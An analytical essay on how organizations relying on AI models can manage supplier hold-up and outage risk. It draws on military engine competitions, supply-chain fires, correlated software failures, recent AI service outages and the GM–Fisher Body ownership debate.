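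From 1984 to 1994, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney competed every year for a share of the Air Force's engine orders, in what became known as the Great Engine War. General Electric won 75% of the engines for 1985, but by 1988 Pratt & Whitney had won back more than half. The Air Force kept both companies in production, but neither could treat its share as safe.

People still disagree about whether the F-16 engine competition saved money. The most favorable figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. In *Defense Acquisitions*, Sullivan (2007) testified for GAO that over the first four years the Air Force spent nearly 30% less than its baseline estimate on buying engines and about 16% less on operating and supporting them, for an overall saving of about 21%. But Pratt & Whitney had said in 2006 that "there is no evidence that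 the F-16 engine competition saved money."

Both sides' claims have weaknesses. The 21% figure depends on how accurate the baseline was, and in 2010 GAO described the same four years of Air Force data as projecting savings. Pratt & Whitney was trying to stop the government from paying for a competitor to its next engine. GAO's 1984 *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* found that splitting the first order cost more than giving it all to either company, though GAO still considered the split reasonable. General Electric offered better warranty terms under the split.

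*Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition* (Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues, 2012) estimates the savings more carefully. It compares what the government paid with what prices would have been if they had fallen only because the manufacturer gained experience. On this basis, competition saved 11% to 18% on engine purchases in the F-16 competition and a similar Navy competition. Competition therefore probably lowered prices, but whether it saved money overall is much less certain, because these figures do not subtract the cost of establishing the second supplier.

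*Thinking About an “Engine War”* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) says the Air Force wanted more reliable engines and got them. Saving money was not the main aim. Some of the improvement may have come from the $600 million spent on the F100 rather than from competition. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm and Glennan, 1993) also attributes the programs' success partly to their low technical risk, since both engines were modified from existing ones.

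The Navy instead had Pratt & Whitney build General Electric's F404 engine to General Electric's design, so the two companies could compete on price and service but not on design. Officials told Sullivan's team that the companies became somewhat more responsive, but that this was not the best form of competition. AI customers face a similar choice. If they buy the same open-weight model from two hosting companies, they can switch easily between them, but both services share the model's faults. A different model takes more work to adopt but can succeed where the first one fails.

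### What a second supplier costs

The most detailed figures on the cost of a second supplier come from a later American fighter, the F-35. Pratt & Whitney made its engine, and Congress paid General Electric and Rolls-Royce to develop a second one. Sullivan estimated that keeping both engines would add between $3.6 billion and $4.5 billion to a $53.4 billion program, before any savings from competition.

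Finishing the second engine's development accounted for $1.4 billion of this. Most of the rest came from lost learning. Workers and factories become more efficient with each engine they build, so two companies that split an order each spend more per engine than one company building them all would. Sullivan put this cost at $3.0 billion if the companies split the orders evenly and $2.1 billion if one of them got 70%.

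Woolsey and colleagues estimated a higher total, $8.8 billion in slightly different dollars, because they counted more of the cost of supporting two designs. The military would need two stocks of spare parts and two teams of support engineers, and its fixed support costs would roughly double.

These differences determined whether the second engine looked worthwhile. GAO calculated that competition had to save 10.3% to 12.3% to pay for itself, which seemed realistic given the results of past competitions. Woolsey and colleagues thought it had to save 18% on both purchase and support costs, or an implausible 40% if it lowered only purchase prices. The Pentagon's cost analysts put the required savings at 25.6%. Congress stopped funding the engine in 2011, as *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* recounts.

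An AI customer avoids the largest of these costs because rival companies have already paid to develop their models. It might lose a volume discount, but its order is usually too small to affect how efficiently a provider runs its service. The duplicated support is harder to avoid. The customer needs two security reviews and staff who know the weaknesses of both models. If each provider withdraws a version every 16 months, the customer will also have to test about three replacements every two years instead of one or two.

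A second source can also make the first supplier less willing to invest at the start. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* describes a trade-off in which the buyer gains the option of a cheaper supplier later, but the first supplier expects less profit. An AI provider that expects to lose part of a customer's work may be less willing to reserve computing capacity or lend its engineers. This matters most when the customer needs something custom-built, and very little when it buys a standard service.

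### Setting up a second AI model

The first step is to separate what the customer can reuse from what suits only one model. The insurer might keep one document on how to assess a claim, and a short file for each model that corrects its tendencies. The rules for who may approve a payment belong in the insurer's own software, where both models have to follow them. The claim records and the connections to the payment system belong there too, with a small adapter for each model.

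To be able to use a second supplier, the insurer may have to give up a useful feature that only one provider offers. It can still use such a feature where the benefit is large, as long as it knows how it would manage without the feature.

The insurer then needs an acceptance test for each task. For medical claims, this could be several hundred settled cases with known correct outcomes, including some that the system should refuse or pass to a person. The insurer sets a minimum score and a time limit, and lists mistakes that would disqualify a model regardless of its average score, such as paying a claim on a canceled policy. It hides some cases from the people who write the prompts so they can't tune the system to the test. The insurer retests both models whenever either provider changes its version.

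A second model that passes the test on old cases can still run into problems in live work. It may lack permission to open certain files or reach its usage limits on a busy Monday. The insurer can find these problems by splitting real claims between the two models. Assigning claims at random within each type allows a fair comparison. If the second model gets only simple claims, the insurer will learn little about whether it could take over the rest.

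The insurer decides how much work the second model should get. It also needs a contract with the second provider that lets it increase that share quickly at an agreed price, and a contract with the first provider that lets it send work elsewhere. It makes sense to tell the first provider about the arrangement before renewal, since a provider that doesn't know about an alternative has no reason to ask for less.

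### What a 20% share buys

The second model yields $4 million a year less than the first when it does all the work, so giving it 20% of the work costs the insurer $0.8 million a year in quality. Suppose the insurer could then move the other 80% within a month for $1 million, because it has already connected and approved the second model. The table shows how this would change the most the first provider could demand over two years.

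| What the insurer would lose by leaving | One provider | 20% with a second |
|---|---|---|
| Better quality of the first model | $8m | $6.4m |
| Moving costs | $9m | $1m |
| Work lost during the move | $10m | $1.3m |
| Most the provider could demand | $27m | $8.7m |

If the chance of a demand is still 20% and the insurer would still concede half, its expected loss falls from $2.7 million to about $0.9 million. The insurer saves $1.8 million over two years but loses $1.6 million from lower quality. The remaining $0.2 million would not pay for much testing, so on this measure alone the arrangement probably loses money.

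Adding a second model looks even worse if the insurer's contract already guarantees six months' notice on the old terms. Notice alone cuts the ceiling to $15 million, and adding the second model cuts it to $5.8 million. But this reduces expected loss by only another $0.9 million, which is less than the loss of quality. An insurer that fears only a price increase may therefore do better to negotiate for notice.

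In a sudden cutoff, the insurer can't limit its loss by conceding half, so it would lose the full $27 million with one provider and $8.7 million with two. A 10% chance of a cutoff therefore makes the second model worth about $1.8 million more over the two years. Notice may not help, since a government order can override it. Axios wrote that the export-control order of June 2026 gave companies another reason to keep their AI tools diversified.

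Using a second model might also lead the first provider to lower its price. A cut of about 13% in the insurer's total fees would make up for the lost quality. That is within the 11% to 18% range from the engine competitions, but the Air Force was by far the largest customer for its engines. One insurer is unlikely to have the same effect on a provider with thousands of customers, unless the insurer negotiates its own rates.

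A smaller share may be better. At 5%, the quality loss falls to $0.2 million a year, while the ceiling rises only to about $10.2 million. This assumes the second model could still take over within a month, even though it would have to handle 20 times its usual work instead of five times. The insurer would also see few examples of how the second model handles rare claims. A reasonable rule is to choose the smallest share that still tests the second model on every important task and lets it take over in time.

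These figures exclude the cost of connecting the second model. An insurer with an established system might have to spend most of the $9 million immediately, and at these odds it would not recover that money within two years. The cost is easier to justify for an insurer that is still building its system, or one that has to retest everything anyway because its provider is withdrawing a version. Others could start by connecting a second model for the one or two tasks that must keep running.

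### Second sources in name only

Wang and colleagues counted 81% of large companies as using three or more model families, but that figure includes some that were only testing them. Testing can make up much of such a total. In the same survey, 44% of companies used Anthropic's models in live work, while more than 63% were using or testing them. Nearly a third of the companies with access to Anthropic's models were therefore not yet relying on them.

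*Change* (2026), a survey by the software company Box, found that respondents used about 3.3 AI tools on average, compared with 2.3 model providers a year earlier. These figures are weak evidence of growth because one counts tools and the other providers. Two tools can also run on the same model.

Companies that use several models in live work may still have no second supplier for a given task. Wang and colleagues report that large companies increasingly send different tasks to different models. If an insurer uses one model for claims and another for customer emails, it has two suppliers but no alternative for either task. It needs both models, much as Volkswagen needed both seat covers and gearbox parts.

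A second model is a usable backup only if it has already been approved for the work. The Pentagon relied on a single AI vendor when it fell out with Anthropic. Washington Technology's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says* reports that the official in charge said he could not easily turn on other models because connecting them to classified systems took so much work. A bank or hospital may face a similar but shorter delay.

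An approved second supplier may not be usable when it is needed if the customer hasn't tested its workflow there. Before the Great Engine War, GAO's *Is The Joint Air Force/Navy Alternate Engine Program Workable?* warned that the backup engine program might not deliver a production-ready engine by the time the military needed it. A customer that uses AI to process claims faces the same risk if it has signed a contract with a second provider but has never run a claim through the second model from the first document to the payment.

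A second supplier's capacity limits are easy to overlook because a small trial rarely reaches them. If a leading provider suddenly stopped serving its customers, many would turn to the same few rivals at once, and customers with only a standard account might have to wait. Reserved capacity solves this but costs money even when unused. A cheaper compromise is to reserve enough for the most urgent tasks and let the others wait.

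A second reseller of the same model protects a customer only against trouble with the first reseller. This can help, as when Windsurf found some Claude capacity through other hosting companies after Anthropic cut its direct supply. But it fails if the developer withdraws the model everywhere, whether by choice or by government order. Even two different models may share a cloud or some other weak point, so a customer could lose both at once. Customers who buy finished software should ask each vendor which model it runs on and whether that could change.

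## Keeping a fallback that works when the main system stops

A fallback keeps essential work going when the main system is unavailable. It only has to serve until the interruption ends, so it can be slow, expensive to run or limited to urgent cases. A few clerks with a printed manual can be enough. A second supplier is mainly meant to improve the customer's bargaining position, so it must be able to take over the work permanently. A fallback also helps in bargaining, because a customer that can keep working during a dispute can hold out for longer.

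The length of the interruption largely determines which fallback makes sense. Hosted models fail often, but usually briefly. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted four incidents in four days that July. Many organizations can let work wait for a few hours. But if they had moved essential work to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, few could have waited out the nearly three weeks when those models were unavailable.

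### Four kinds of fallback

| Fallback | What it can survive | Main limit | How it decays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another hosted model | The main provider stops or leaves | May share a cloud or network with the main system, or run short of capacity | Its provider withdraws the version |
| Open-weight model on the organization's own machines | Every outside provider stops | Needs computers and staff to run it | Nobody copies over changes made to the main system |
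| Simpler software | No AI model is available | Handles only routine cases | Its rules go out of date |
| Trained people | Neither AI nor simpler software can decide | Slow, and limited by staff numbers | Skills fade and people leave |

Another hosted model is usually the fallback closest to the main system in quality and the easiest to set up. An open-weight model costs more to keep ready, but no provider can withdraw the organization's copy. People and simpler software lack most of the main system's speed or range, but they are less likely to fail for the same reasons.

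An insurer could combine several fallbacks. Suppose it receives 1,000 claims a day. During an interruption, it settles 300 small claims a day by fixed rules, trained staff handle the 300 most urgent, and the other 400 wait. After ten days, the backlog is 4,000 claims. If the main system can process 1,200 claims a day when it returns, clearing the backlog takes another 20 days because new claims keep arriving. The plan has to cover the recovery as well as the interruption, including who tells waiting customers about the delay.

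### Why two systems can stop together

Suppose a main system and its backup are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down at once for 1% of 1% of the year, which is about 53 minutes. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for an event that disables both systems. If a tenth of each system's downtime has a shared cause, that cause stops both for 8.8 hours a year. Independent failures that happen to overlap add about 43 minutes, for a total of about 9.5 hours.

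Buying a more reliable backup hardly helps in the second case, because even one that never failed on its own would leave the customer with the 8.8 hours. Removing half the shared causes would save more than four hours.

#### The outages of September 3, 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for some users on the same morning. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

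Anthropic began investigating errors at 6:26 a.m. Pacific time and reported that they had ended by 9:16, according to its updates as copied in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Grok went down at 6:30 for about three and a half hours. OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted from about 7:43 to 8:17, as Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported. Based on those times, all three services had problems at the same time for about 34 minutes. The overlap may have been longer, because OpenAI kept an incident open for nearly two hours, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

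The Claude and Grok outages began within minutes of each other and may well have had a shared cause. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed an outage at its computing center in Memphis and apologized to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) records that Anthropic had agreed in May to use all the capacity of one SpaceXAI data center in Memphis, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic as a user of another. Anthropic planned to use the first to answer subscribers' requests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026).

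However, Anthropic attributed its outage only to an infrastructure issue, and Xinhua noted that no public information confirmed a common cause. OpenAI's routing error started more than an hour later and may have been a coincidence. Whatever caused the outages, a customer using Claude as its main system and Grok as its backup had two competing providers that both depended on computers in Memphis, which few customers would discover by comparing the two contracts.

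#### The Cloudflare failure of November 2025

The cause of an earlier joint outage is much clearer. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic for about 20% of the world's websites. On November 18, 2025, it changed the permissions on a database, which doubled the size of a file it sends to all its machines. The software that reads the file could not handle the larger size and crashed. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours later (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

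The failure disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Anthropic blamed an unnamed third-party vendor in its updates that day, which are reproduced in IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025). OpenAI (2025) also blamed an outside networking provider, but its phone apps and its API, the connection that other software uses to reach its models, kept working throughout. Staff who used ChatGPT in a browser could have switched to the phone app. A second route to the same model is a very cheap fallback, but it doesn't help if the model itself stops.

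Cloudflare was running two generations of its traffic software at the time. The new one returned errors, while the old one kept running but gave every visitor the lowest possible score on a test for bots, so websites that block bots would have turned away real people. A fallback that keeps giving wrong answers can do more damage than one that stops, because nobody knows to intervene. During the recovery, a backlog of login attempts also overloaded Cloudflare's control panel.

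Cloudflare's public status page also went down during the incident, even though it ran on separate infrastructure. Some engineers suspected an attack on both, but Prince writes that it was a coincidence. Timing alone doesn't show that the events of September 3 were connected either.

#### Backups inside the providers

Providers' own backups have failed in ways that a customer's could. On July 19, 2026, OpenAI lost one copy of a database used to check users' identities and found that the remaining copies in the region could not carry the full load. Its automatic failover moved too little traffic elsewhere, so engineers began redirecting traffic by hand 38 minutes after the trouble started, according to ilert's *OpenAI*. OpenAI (2026) reported that two days later, unintended maintenance by a supplier disrupted an identity database and reduced its backup capacity. In another incident, one maintenance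 job disabled both backup copies of a database at once, and up to 75% of ChatGPT requests failed, according to OpenAI.

In all three incidents OpenAI had backups, but they were too small or depended on the same maintenance work as the system they protected. A customer can look for the same weaknesses by listing everything its main system and fallback both need. Besides the obvious clouds and networks, this can include the login service, the database of customer records, the office internet connection and the one engineer who knows how to switch over. Two providers in the same country may also be subject to the same government order.

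### Systems that make the same mistakes

Two systems can run on separate equipment and still fail on the same cases. Software engineers first studied this with N-version programming, in which several teams independently write the same program and the majority answer is used. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs all ran on the same million random inputs.

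The 27 programs were individually very reliable, and 23 of them were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

The results for individual pairs of programs are even more relevant to choosing a backup. One program failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the other university failed on all of them. The second program was right 99.9% of the time overall, yet it would have been useless as a backup for the first. The least reliable of the 27 programs, with 9,656 failures, would have been far better, because it failed on only 36 of the 323.

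About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also warn that their result, which came from short programs written mostly by inexperienced students, may not extend to other programs. They conclude only that backups of this kind may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts.

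#### Do different AI models fail together?

Different AI models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The overlap was substantial, and it was greater among more accurate models. A customer that picks the two best models on a ranking may therefore get less variety than it expects.

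Copies of a single model add very little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model forecast the answers to questions by trading with each other. Their errors were so similar that the ten had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone (70.2%). According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), AI has made extra versions of a program much cheaper, and people are experimenting with N-version programming again. However, ten versions from one model could repeat each other's faults.

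How much these shared errors matter depends on why the main system stopped. If it stopped because of a power cut, a backup that makes the same mistakes leaves the insurer no worse off than on an ordinary day. If the insurer turned it off because it was misreading a new type of medical form, the backup may misread the form too. Shared errors also matter if the insurer uses the second model to check the first. In the last two cases, people or simpler software would be a better choice, as long as they do not rely on the same wrong information.

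*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) argues for measuring how often several models all fail on the same case, as well as how often each one fails. Ordinary testing measures this poorly because joint failures can be very rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot establish that failures are independent for the most reliable software. The insurer would face a milder version of this problem. If each of two models gets 1% of claims wrong and their errors are independent, both would fail on about one claim in 10,000, and a test on 500 claims could not distinguish that rate from one in 1,000.

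A more efficient test is to run the backup on past claims that the main system got wrong. If the backup also gets 60 out of 100 of these wrong, the insurer needs something else for such claims, even if the backup does well on average.

### Two factory fires

Toyota bought nearly all of its proportioning valves, a small brake part, from one factory owned by its supplier, Aisin Seiki. The factory burned down on February 1, 1997. Toyota held little stock and had to close most of its Japanese assembly lines within days, but it reopened them within about a week of the fire.

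Toshihiro Nishiguchi and Alexandre Beaudet described the recovery in their 1998 article *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire*. More than 200 companies helped, including many that had never made the valves. They worked from Aisin's drawings, improvised with the machine tools they had, and sent the parts to Aisin for assembly and inspection. They didn't haggle over payment or technical rights first, although they had great leverage over Toyota.

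Toyota had no backup factory. It recovered because other companies had general skills and equipment, could get the drawings, and expected to deal with Toyota for years. An AI customer's equivalent of the drawings is the procedures, test cases and records it keeps outside any one model. But it probably can't count on the same goodwill, because most AI customers are small compared with their suppliers, and a replacement provider that is short of capacity has little reason to serve a new customer first.

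The second fire shows why it matters to notice a problem early. On March 17, 2000, lightning started a fire at a Philips chip factory in Albuquerque, New Mexico, that supplied the phone makers Nokia and Ericsson. Workers put it out within minutes, but smoke and water contaminated the rooms where Philips made the chips. Philips first told its customers to expect a delay of about a week.

Almar Latour's 2001 Wall Street Journal article, *Trial by Fire*, describes what followed. Nokia began checking on the affected parts every day and soon learned that the disruption would last much longer. It got other suppliers to make some of the chips, changed designs so it could use them, and pressed Philips to find capacity in its other factories. Ericsson's staff took longer to alert senior managers, and the company had no other source for some of the chips. Ericsson estimated that it lost at least $400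 million in potential sales. Its phone business lost far more than that in 2000, but weak products and marketing contributed, so the fire explains only part of the difference between the two companies.

Nokia and Ericsson had received the same reassuring forecast from their supplier. Nokia decided to check it. By the time Ericsson understood the problem, other customers had taken much of the spare capacity. Customers of a failing AI provider could also have to compete for spare capacity. A rule such as "switch if service has not returned after four hours" is therefore safer than waiting for the provider's next estimate, provided that the fallback can handle the work.

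### What a standby is worth to the insurer

A warm standby is a tested replacement that an organization keeps ready to take over at short notice. Unlike the second model that took 20% of the insurer's claims, it does no regular work, so the insurer loses no quality while the main system is running. If a standby removed the six-month gap and cut moving costs from $9 million to $1 million, the most the provider could demand over two years would fall from $27 million to $9 million. The main system's better quality would account for $8 million of that.

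At the earlier estimates, a standby that costs $3 million over those two years would not be worth buying on hold-up grounds alone. It lowers the possible demand by $18 million, but with a 20% chance of a demand and the insurer conceding half the maximum, the expected saving is only $1.8 million. To justify the cost, the chance of a demand multiplied by the share conceded would have to be more than one sixth. If the insurer expects to concede half, the chance of a demand would have to be more than one in three.

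The case is weaker still if the insurer already has six months' notice on the old terms.

| Protection | Most the provider could demand over two years |
|---|---|
| None | $27m |
| Six months' notice | $15m |
| Warm standby | $9m |
| Both | $7m |

Adding a standby to the notice period lowers the maximum by only $8 million, which raises the threshold from one sixth to three eighths. An insurer that expects to concede half of the maximum would need to think a demand at least 75% likely for the standby to be worth buying.

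The benefits of notice and a standby partly overlap because both prevent the same $10 million loss of work during the six-month gap. Notice alone lowers the maximum by $12 million and a standby alone lowers it by $18 million, but together they lower it by $20 million, not $30 million. An organization that adds up the separate benefits of its contract, second supplier and fallback will therefore overestimate its protection.

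As with the second model, the standby is worth more if the system could be cut off suddenly despite a notice clause. A 10% chance of a permanent cutoff at the start of the two years adds $1.8 million to the standby's value. The total benefit is then $3.6 million without a notice clause, which is more than the standby costs, or $2.6 million with one, which is slightly less. An insurer that could not survive the loss might still buy both.

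Short outages cost little. The main system produces $30 million of value a year, so a three-hour outage costs about $10,000 if that value is spread evenly over the year. Even 88 hours of downtime a year would cost about $0.3 million. The figure would be much higher for a hospital or an emergency line, where the work cannot wait.

A cheaper fallback may be worth its cost even when a full standby isn't. In the earlier example, having staff who could do the work by hand during the gap lowered the amount that could be demanded by $8 million. At the original odds, keeping those staff in practice is worth up to $0.8 million over two years, counting only the protection against hold-up.

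### Exit drills

In an exit drill, an organization turns off its access to the main system and does real work without it. This tests things that a document review can miss. A careful organization builds up to the full drill. It can first run yesterday's cases through the fallback and compare the results, then switch one process to the fallback for an hour, and later for a full day without warning the staff.

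The drill needs to run under a normal workload, a lesson ilert draws from OpenAI's July outage. It also needs to include the return to the main system, since the insurer could pay a claim twice if the two sets of records don't match. It is useful to measure how long the switch took, how many cases the fallback handled, how many it got wrong and how big the backlog was at the end. A manager should be able to stop the drill, and the most dangerous cases can stay on the main system until drills without them have gone well.

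How often to hold drills depends on how quickly hidden faults appear. Suppose something breaks the fallback at random, about once a year on average, and nobody notices until the next drill. The fallback would then be out of order about 37% of the time with yearly drills, about 21% with drills every six months, and about 4% with monthly drills. A short monthly check with a longer rehearsal once or twice a year is a sensible compromise.

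### Losing the skill to do the work by hand

People are the fallback that organizations most easily assume they still have. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterward. The study was not a randomized trial, so differences between the patients may explain part of the decline. But it suggests that even experienced professionals can get worse at working without AI within months.

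Some skills last longer than others. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but the pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next step and recognizing instrument failures. Claims staff might similarly remember how to fill in the forms but lose the judgment to decide a disputed case.

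The insurer can slow this loss by having a rotating group of staff settle a small share of claims without seeing the AI's answer. Some of the claims should be difficult, because practice on easy claims maintains the wrong skills. New employees need this practice most, since they may never have done the work by hand. The exercise also gives the insurer an independent check on the main system's accuracy.

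### Signs that a fallback has decayed

A fallback usually decays because it doesn't change along with the main system. The clearest warning sign is that the last full drill was before the latest major change. For a standby model, other signs are an announced withdrawal date, an expired password or a usage limit that hasn't risen with the workload. The standby may also keep passing its original tests even though the main system now does tasks those tests don't cover.

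If the fallback is manual work, the insurer can check how many of the people who took part in the last drill still work there, and whether they finished as many claims per hour as in the drill before it. It should also be suspicious if every drill succeeds but takes place on a quiet morning with the same two experts in the room. A drill on a busy Monday while those two are on vacation would be a better test of the fallback.

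## Deciding whether to own the system

No provider can hold up an organization that runs its own model. But the organization then has to pay for the model's upkeep and do without improvements that a specialist would have made. It also needs chips, computing capacity and skilled staff, and whoever supplies those may have leverage of their own.

### What ownership changes

Early writers on hold-up explained why a firm might want to buy its supplier, but said less about why the same people would behave differently under one owner. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart offered an answer in 1986, and Hart and John Moore extended it in 1990. Their property-rights theory assumes that contracts are incomplete, so somebody has to decide how to use an asset when something happens that the contract doesn't cover. Grossman and Hart called the rights to make these decisions residual control rights, and defined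 ownership as having them. The owner of an AI model can decide when to retire it, whom to serve and what to change, except where a contract already covers those decisions.

Ownership matters in this theory because it changes how the two sides bargain. The theory assumes that they always reach a deal eventually and share the gains from cooperating. An owner can walk away with the asset, so it gets a better share. Because both sides know this in advance, the owner invests more and the other side invests less. A merger therefore moves the exposure to hold-up from one side to the other without removing it.

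Suppose an insurer and an AI developer work on a claims system. The insurer can spend $6 million reorganizing its work around the system, which adds $10 million to the value they create together. The developer can spend $8 million making the system better at claims, which adds $14 million. No court could judge whether either had done its job properly, so they divide the proceeds only after spending the money, and they split equally whatever depends on their cooperation.

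If the developer owns the system, it can get $12 million of the improvement's $14 million value by selling the improvement to other insurers. It also gets half of the remaining $2 million, for a total of $13 million, so its investment is profitable. Because the insurer's reorganization is worthless without the system, the insurer would receive only $5 million for spending $6 million, so it doesn't invest.

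If the insurer owns the system, it can get $8 million of its $10 million without the developer's help. It receives $9 million in total, so it invests. But the developer can no longer sell its improvement elsewhere. It would receive $7 million for work that costs $8 million, so it doesn't make the improvement.

| Owner | Insurer invests? | Developer invests? | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No | Yes | $6m |
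| Insurer | Yes | No | $4m |
| Both, each with a veto | No | No | None |
| Ideal result | Yes | Yes | $10m |

Developer ownership is better in this case, but the insurer still doesn't make the investment that would have produced $4 million. The answer would be different if the insurer's work mattered more. Joint ownership is worst because neither side can use the system without the other's consent, so each expects to receive only half of what its investment produces. Hart and Moore reached the same conclusion about shared vetoes in their basic model.

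Grossman and Hart's own example was insurance. Some American insurers own their client lists, while others let the agent own the list. An agent who owns the list can take the clients to another insurer, and so has more reason to look after them. Grossman and Hart argued that this explains why independent agents are more common in fire and casualty insurance, where renewals depend heavily on the agent's effort, than in life insurance.

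By the same reasoning, a developer should usually own a general-purpose model, because the developer does most of the work of improving it and can sell it to thousands of customers. The insurer should own its claims procedures, test cases and records, because these depend mostly on its own effort.

The theory leaves out the cost of interrupted service, which matters a great deal to AI customers. It assumes that the two sides settle without a stoppage, so all the waste comes from worthwhile investments that neither side makes. Williamson put more weight on the cost of disputes after the contract is signed. If an organization could not survive a stoppage while it argued over terms, ownership is worth more to it than the example suggests.

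### General Motors and Fisher Body

The most famous case of a firm buying its supplier is General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body, which made car bodies. In the early 1920s, car buyers were switching from open cars to closed ones. Each closed model needed its own set of expensive dies for the metal panels, and those dies were of little use to another carmaker.

GM was already buying most of Fisher's output in 1917, but it worried about losing Fisher as a supplier. By 1919 Fisher had a very large order from Ford and a tentative partnership with another carmaker, Willys-Overland. That September GM agreed to pay $27.6 million for new shares that gave it 60% of Fisher, and the two companies signed a ten-year supply contract.

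*The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (Coase, 2000) sets out the terms of the contract between the two companies. GM would buy its closed bodies from Fisher, as far as Fisher could supply them. This protected Fisher's investment, since GM could not threaten to buy elsewhere. GM was protected because Fisher had to sell at cost plus 17.6% and could not charge GM more than it charged others for similar products.

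The 60% stake did not give GM control. For five years, GM could vote its shares only with the agreement of Fisher's side. It chose half of the 14 directors and two of the seven members of the committee in charge of operations. The six Fisher brothers kept running the company.

In their 1978 article, Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued that Fisher later used this contract to hold up GM. Fisher could add 17.6% to wages and transport costs, so it profited from using too much labor and from refusing to put its plants next to GM's. GM ended the arrangement in 1926 by buying the other 40% of Fisher. Textbooks repeated the story for decades. *The holdup game* (2020) points out that the Fisher case was only one of several examples in the article, and that hold-up is well defined in theory but "elusive" in the evidence.

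#### The objections

Three articles in the April 2000 issue of the *Journal of Law and Economics* rejected this account, and Benjamin Klein replied in the same issue. Coase disputed the claim about location, pointing out that Fisher had opened plants near GM's factories in Michigan, Missouri, Wisconsin, California, New York and Ohio between 1922 and 1925. The main evidence for the hold-up was testimony by GM's president, Alfred Sloan, who complained that the Fishers did not want to pay for new plants. Coase read this as a disagreement about who should pay. GM had paid for at least one plant itself, and Coase had found in 1932 that customers normally paid for equipment that only they could use.

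Coase also thought it absurd that the Fisher brothers would cheat a company they were helping to run. Fred Fisher had sat on GM's executive committee since 1922, and Lawrence Fisher became head of Cadillac in 1925. Fisher Body would also have lost business with its other customers if it had used wasteful methods.

Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, argued that GM mainly wanted the Fisher brothers themselves. It had bought its first stake in Fisher Body to get their knowledge of body-making, and it bought the rest because it feared they would leave and because the companies disagreed over how to finance new plants. The hold-up Freeland found came after the merger, in 1933 and 1934, when the brothers, by then GM employees, threatened to leave together unless they received options on GM shares. GM gave them half of what they asked for.

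Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber concluded in *The Fable of Fisher Body* (2000) that the relationship between GM and Fisher Body before 1926 showed "trust rather than opportunism." According to Organizations and Markets' *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006), they thought GM bought the rest of Fisher to coordinate production and inventories better.

#### Klein's reply

In *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, Klein (2000) conceded that Fisher initially put its plants in sensible places. Of the 14 plants it added from 1919 to 1924, 12 were near GM factories. Klein argued that the contract broke down only in 1925, when GM's output rose 42% and customers switched rapidly to closed cars. Fisher's sales of closed bodies to GM roughly tripled in two years.

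This growth made the price formula too generous. The 17.6% was probably meant to pay for Fisher's buildings, dies and overheads. If Fisher spent $10 million on labor and materials, it would receive $1.76 million to cover these other costs. If production then tripled using the same dies, it would receive $5.28 million, although its capital costs would have hardly changed. An AI contract that charges by volume can become one-sided in the same way when a customer's use grows.

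Klein put the most weight on a dispute over Flint, Michigan, where GM assembled Buicks. GM wanted Fisher to build a body plant there. Fisher preferred to keep making the bodies in Detroit, 57 miles away, where it also served Chrysler. GM had to pay the extra shipping and handling costs plus 17.6%. The day after the merger took effect, GM announced an expansion program that included a body plant in Flint, which eventually became the largest in the world.

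Klein also answered the other objections:

- Freeland had suggested that the two sides might have renegotiated the supply contract in 1924. But Fisher's directors told shareholders in May 1926 that it was still running and had been "exceedingly profitable."
- GM's voting restrictions ended in 1924, but Sloan testified that the company still felt bound to respect the contract and the minority shareholders.
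- The brothers' posts at GM did not align their interests with GM's. They owned about 20% of Fisher and less than 2% of GM, so they gained when money moved from GM to Fisher.
- The options they won in 1934 were worth only about $1 million, compared with the $65 million in GM shares that they received in the merger.

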